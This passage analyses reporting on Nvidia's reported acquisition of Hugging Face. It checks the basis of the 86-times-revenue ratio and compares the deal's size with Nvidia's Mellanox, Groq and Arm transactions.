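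It is less clear which price to compare with revenue. Nvidia expects to spend up to $12.9 billion in all, so a ratio of 86, based on that total, is reasonable. But a price-to-revenue ratio usually compares what a buyer pays for a business with what the business sells, and the retention program pays for work that employees have yet to do. Under US accounting rules, a buyer normally records such pay as a staff cost over the period the employees must stay, separately from the purchase price. The purchase price in Nvidia's accounts will therefore probably be closer to $11.9 billion.

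The revenue figure is the less reliable part of this calculation. It came from The Information, as TechSpot made clear when it gave the ratio in August. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) repeated the ratio of 86 on the day of the announcement, and Estrada used it the next morning without naming the source of the revenue figure. By then Nvidia had confirmed the price, so the whole ratio could look official, but neither Huang's post nor the two summaries of the filing gave a revenue figure.

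The $150 million is also an annualized figure, up from roughly $100 million two months earlier, according to The Next Web. If both figures are right, revenue over the previous twelve months was probably well below $150 million, and the price was more than 86 times that revenue. If Hugging Face keeps growing nearly that fast, the price will be a much lower multiple of its next year's revenue. In either case, revenue explains little of the price. Dan Ives, an analyst Estrada interviewed, justified it by the "scarcity" of a company like Hugging Face.

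### Was it Nvidia's largest deal?

TechSpot wrote in August that Hugging Face would become Nvidia's "largest completed takeover", ahead of Mellanox, the networking equipment maker Nvidia bought for $7 billion in 2020. Estrada and Semafor called the Hugging Face purchase Nvidia's second-largest deal, behind the roughly $20 billion Groq agreement of December 2025. Both rankings can be right because TechSpot counted only purchases of whole companies, which excludes the Groq agreement.

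Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its top executives rather than buying the company. Yahoo Finance's *Nvidia expands AI empire with Groq licensing deal, poaching startup's top execs* describes the license as "non-exclusive", so Groq can still offer the same technology to others. Estrada accurately called the arrangement a "licensing and talent deal". Semafor called it a non-exclusive agreement "to buy assets", which sounds more like a purchase.

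The $20 billion figure came from a CNBC report that Nvidia had agreed to acquire Groq for cash. Groq announced a licensing agreement instead and did not disclose the financial terms. The second-place ranking therefore compares a price that Nvidia published with one that it had not confirmed when the Groq deal was announced. The order would change only if CNBC's figure were more than 50% too high.

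These rankings hold at every reported price for Hugging Face. The lowest, $11.9 billion, is 1.7 times what Nvidia paid for Mellanox, and the highest, Bloomberg's $14 billion, is well below the $20 billion Groq deal. The rankings do depend on which transactions are counted. The failed purchase of Arm, which TechSpot valued at $40 billion, was larger still, so Hugging Face would rank third on a list that included both Arm and Groq. A broader list might also include Nvidia's investments in AI labs, which Colette Kress put at nearly $50 billion in total. Estrada quoted that figure in the same article but does not seem to have counted any of the investments in the ranking.

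HotHardware's *It's Official* (2026) avoided the problem by calling the purchase "one of the largest acquisitions in NVIDIA's history". TechSpot was more informative and correctly specified that the deal must close first. Until then, Mellanox remains Nvidia's largest completed takeover.
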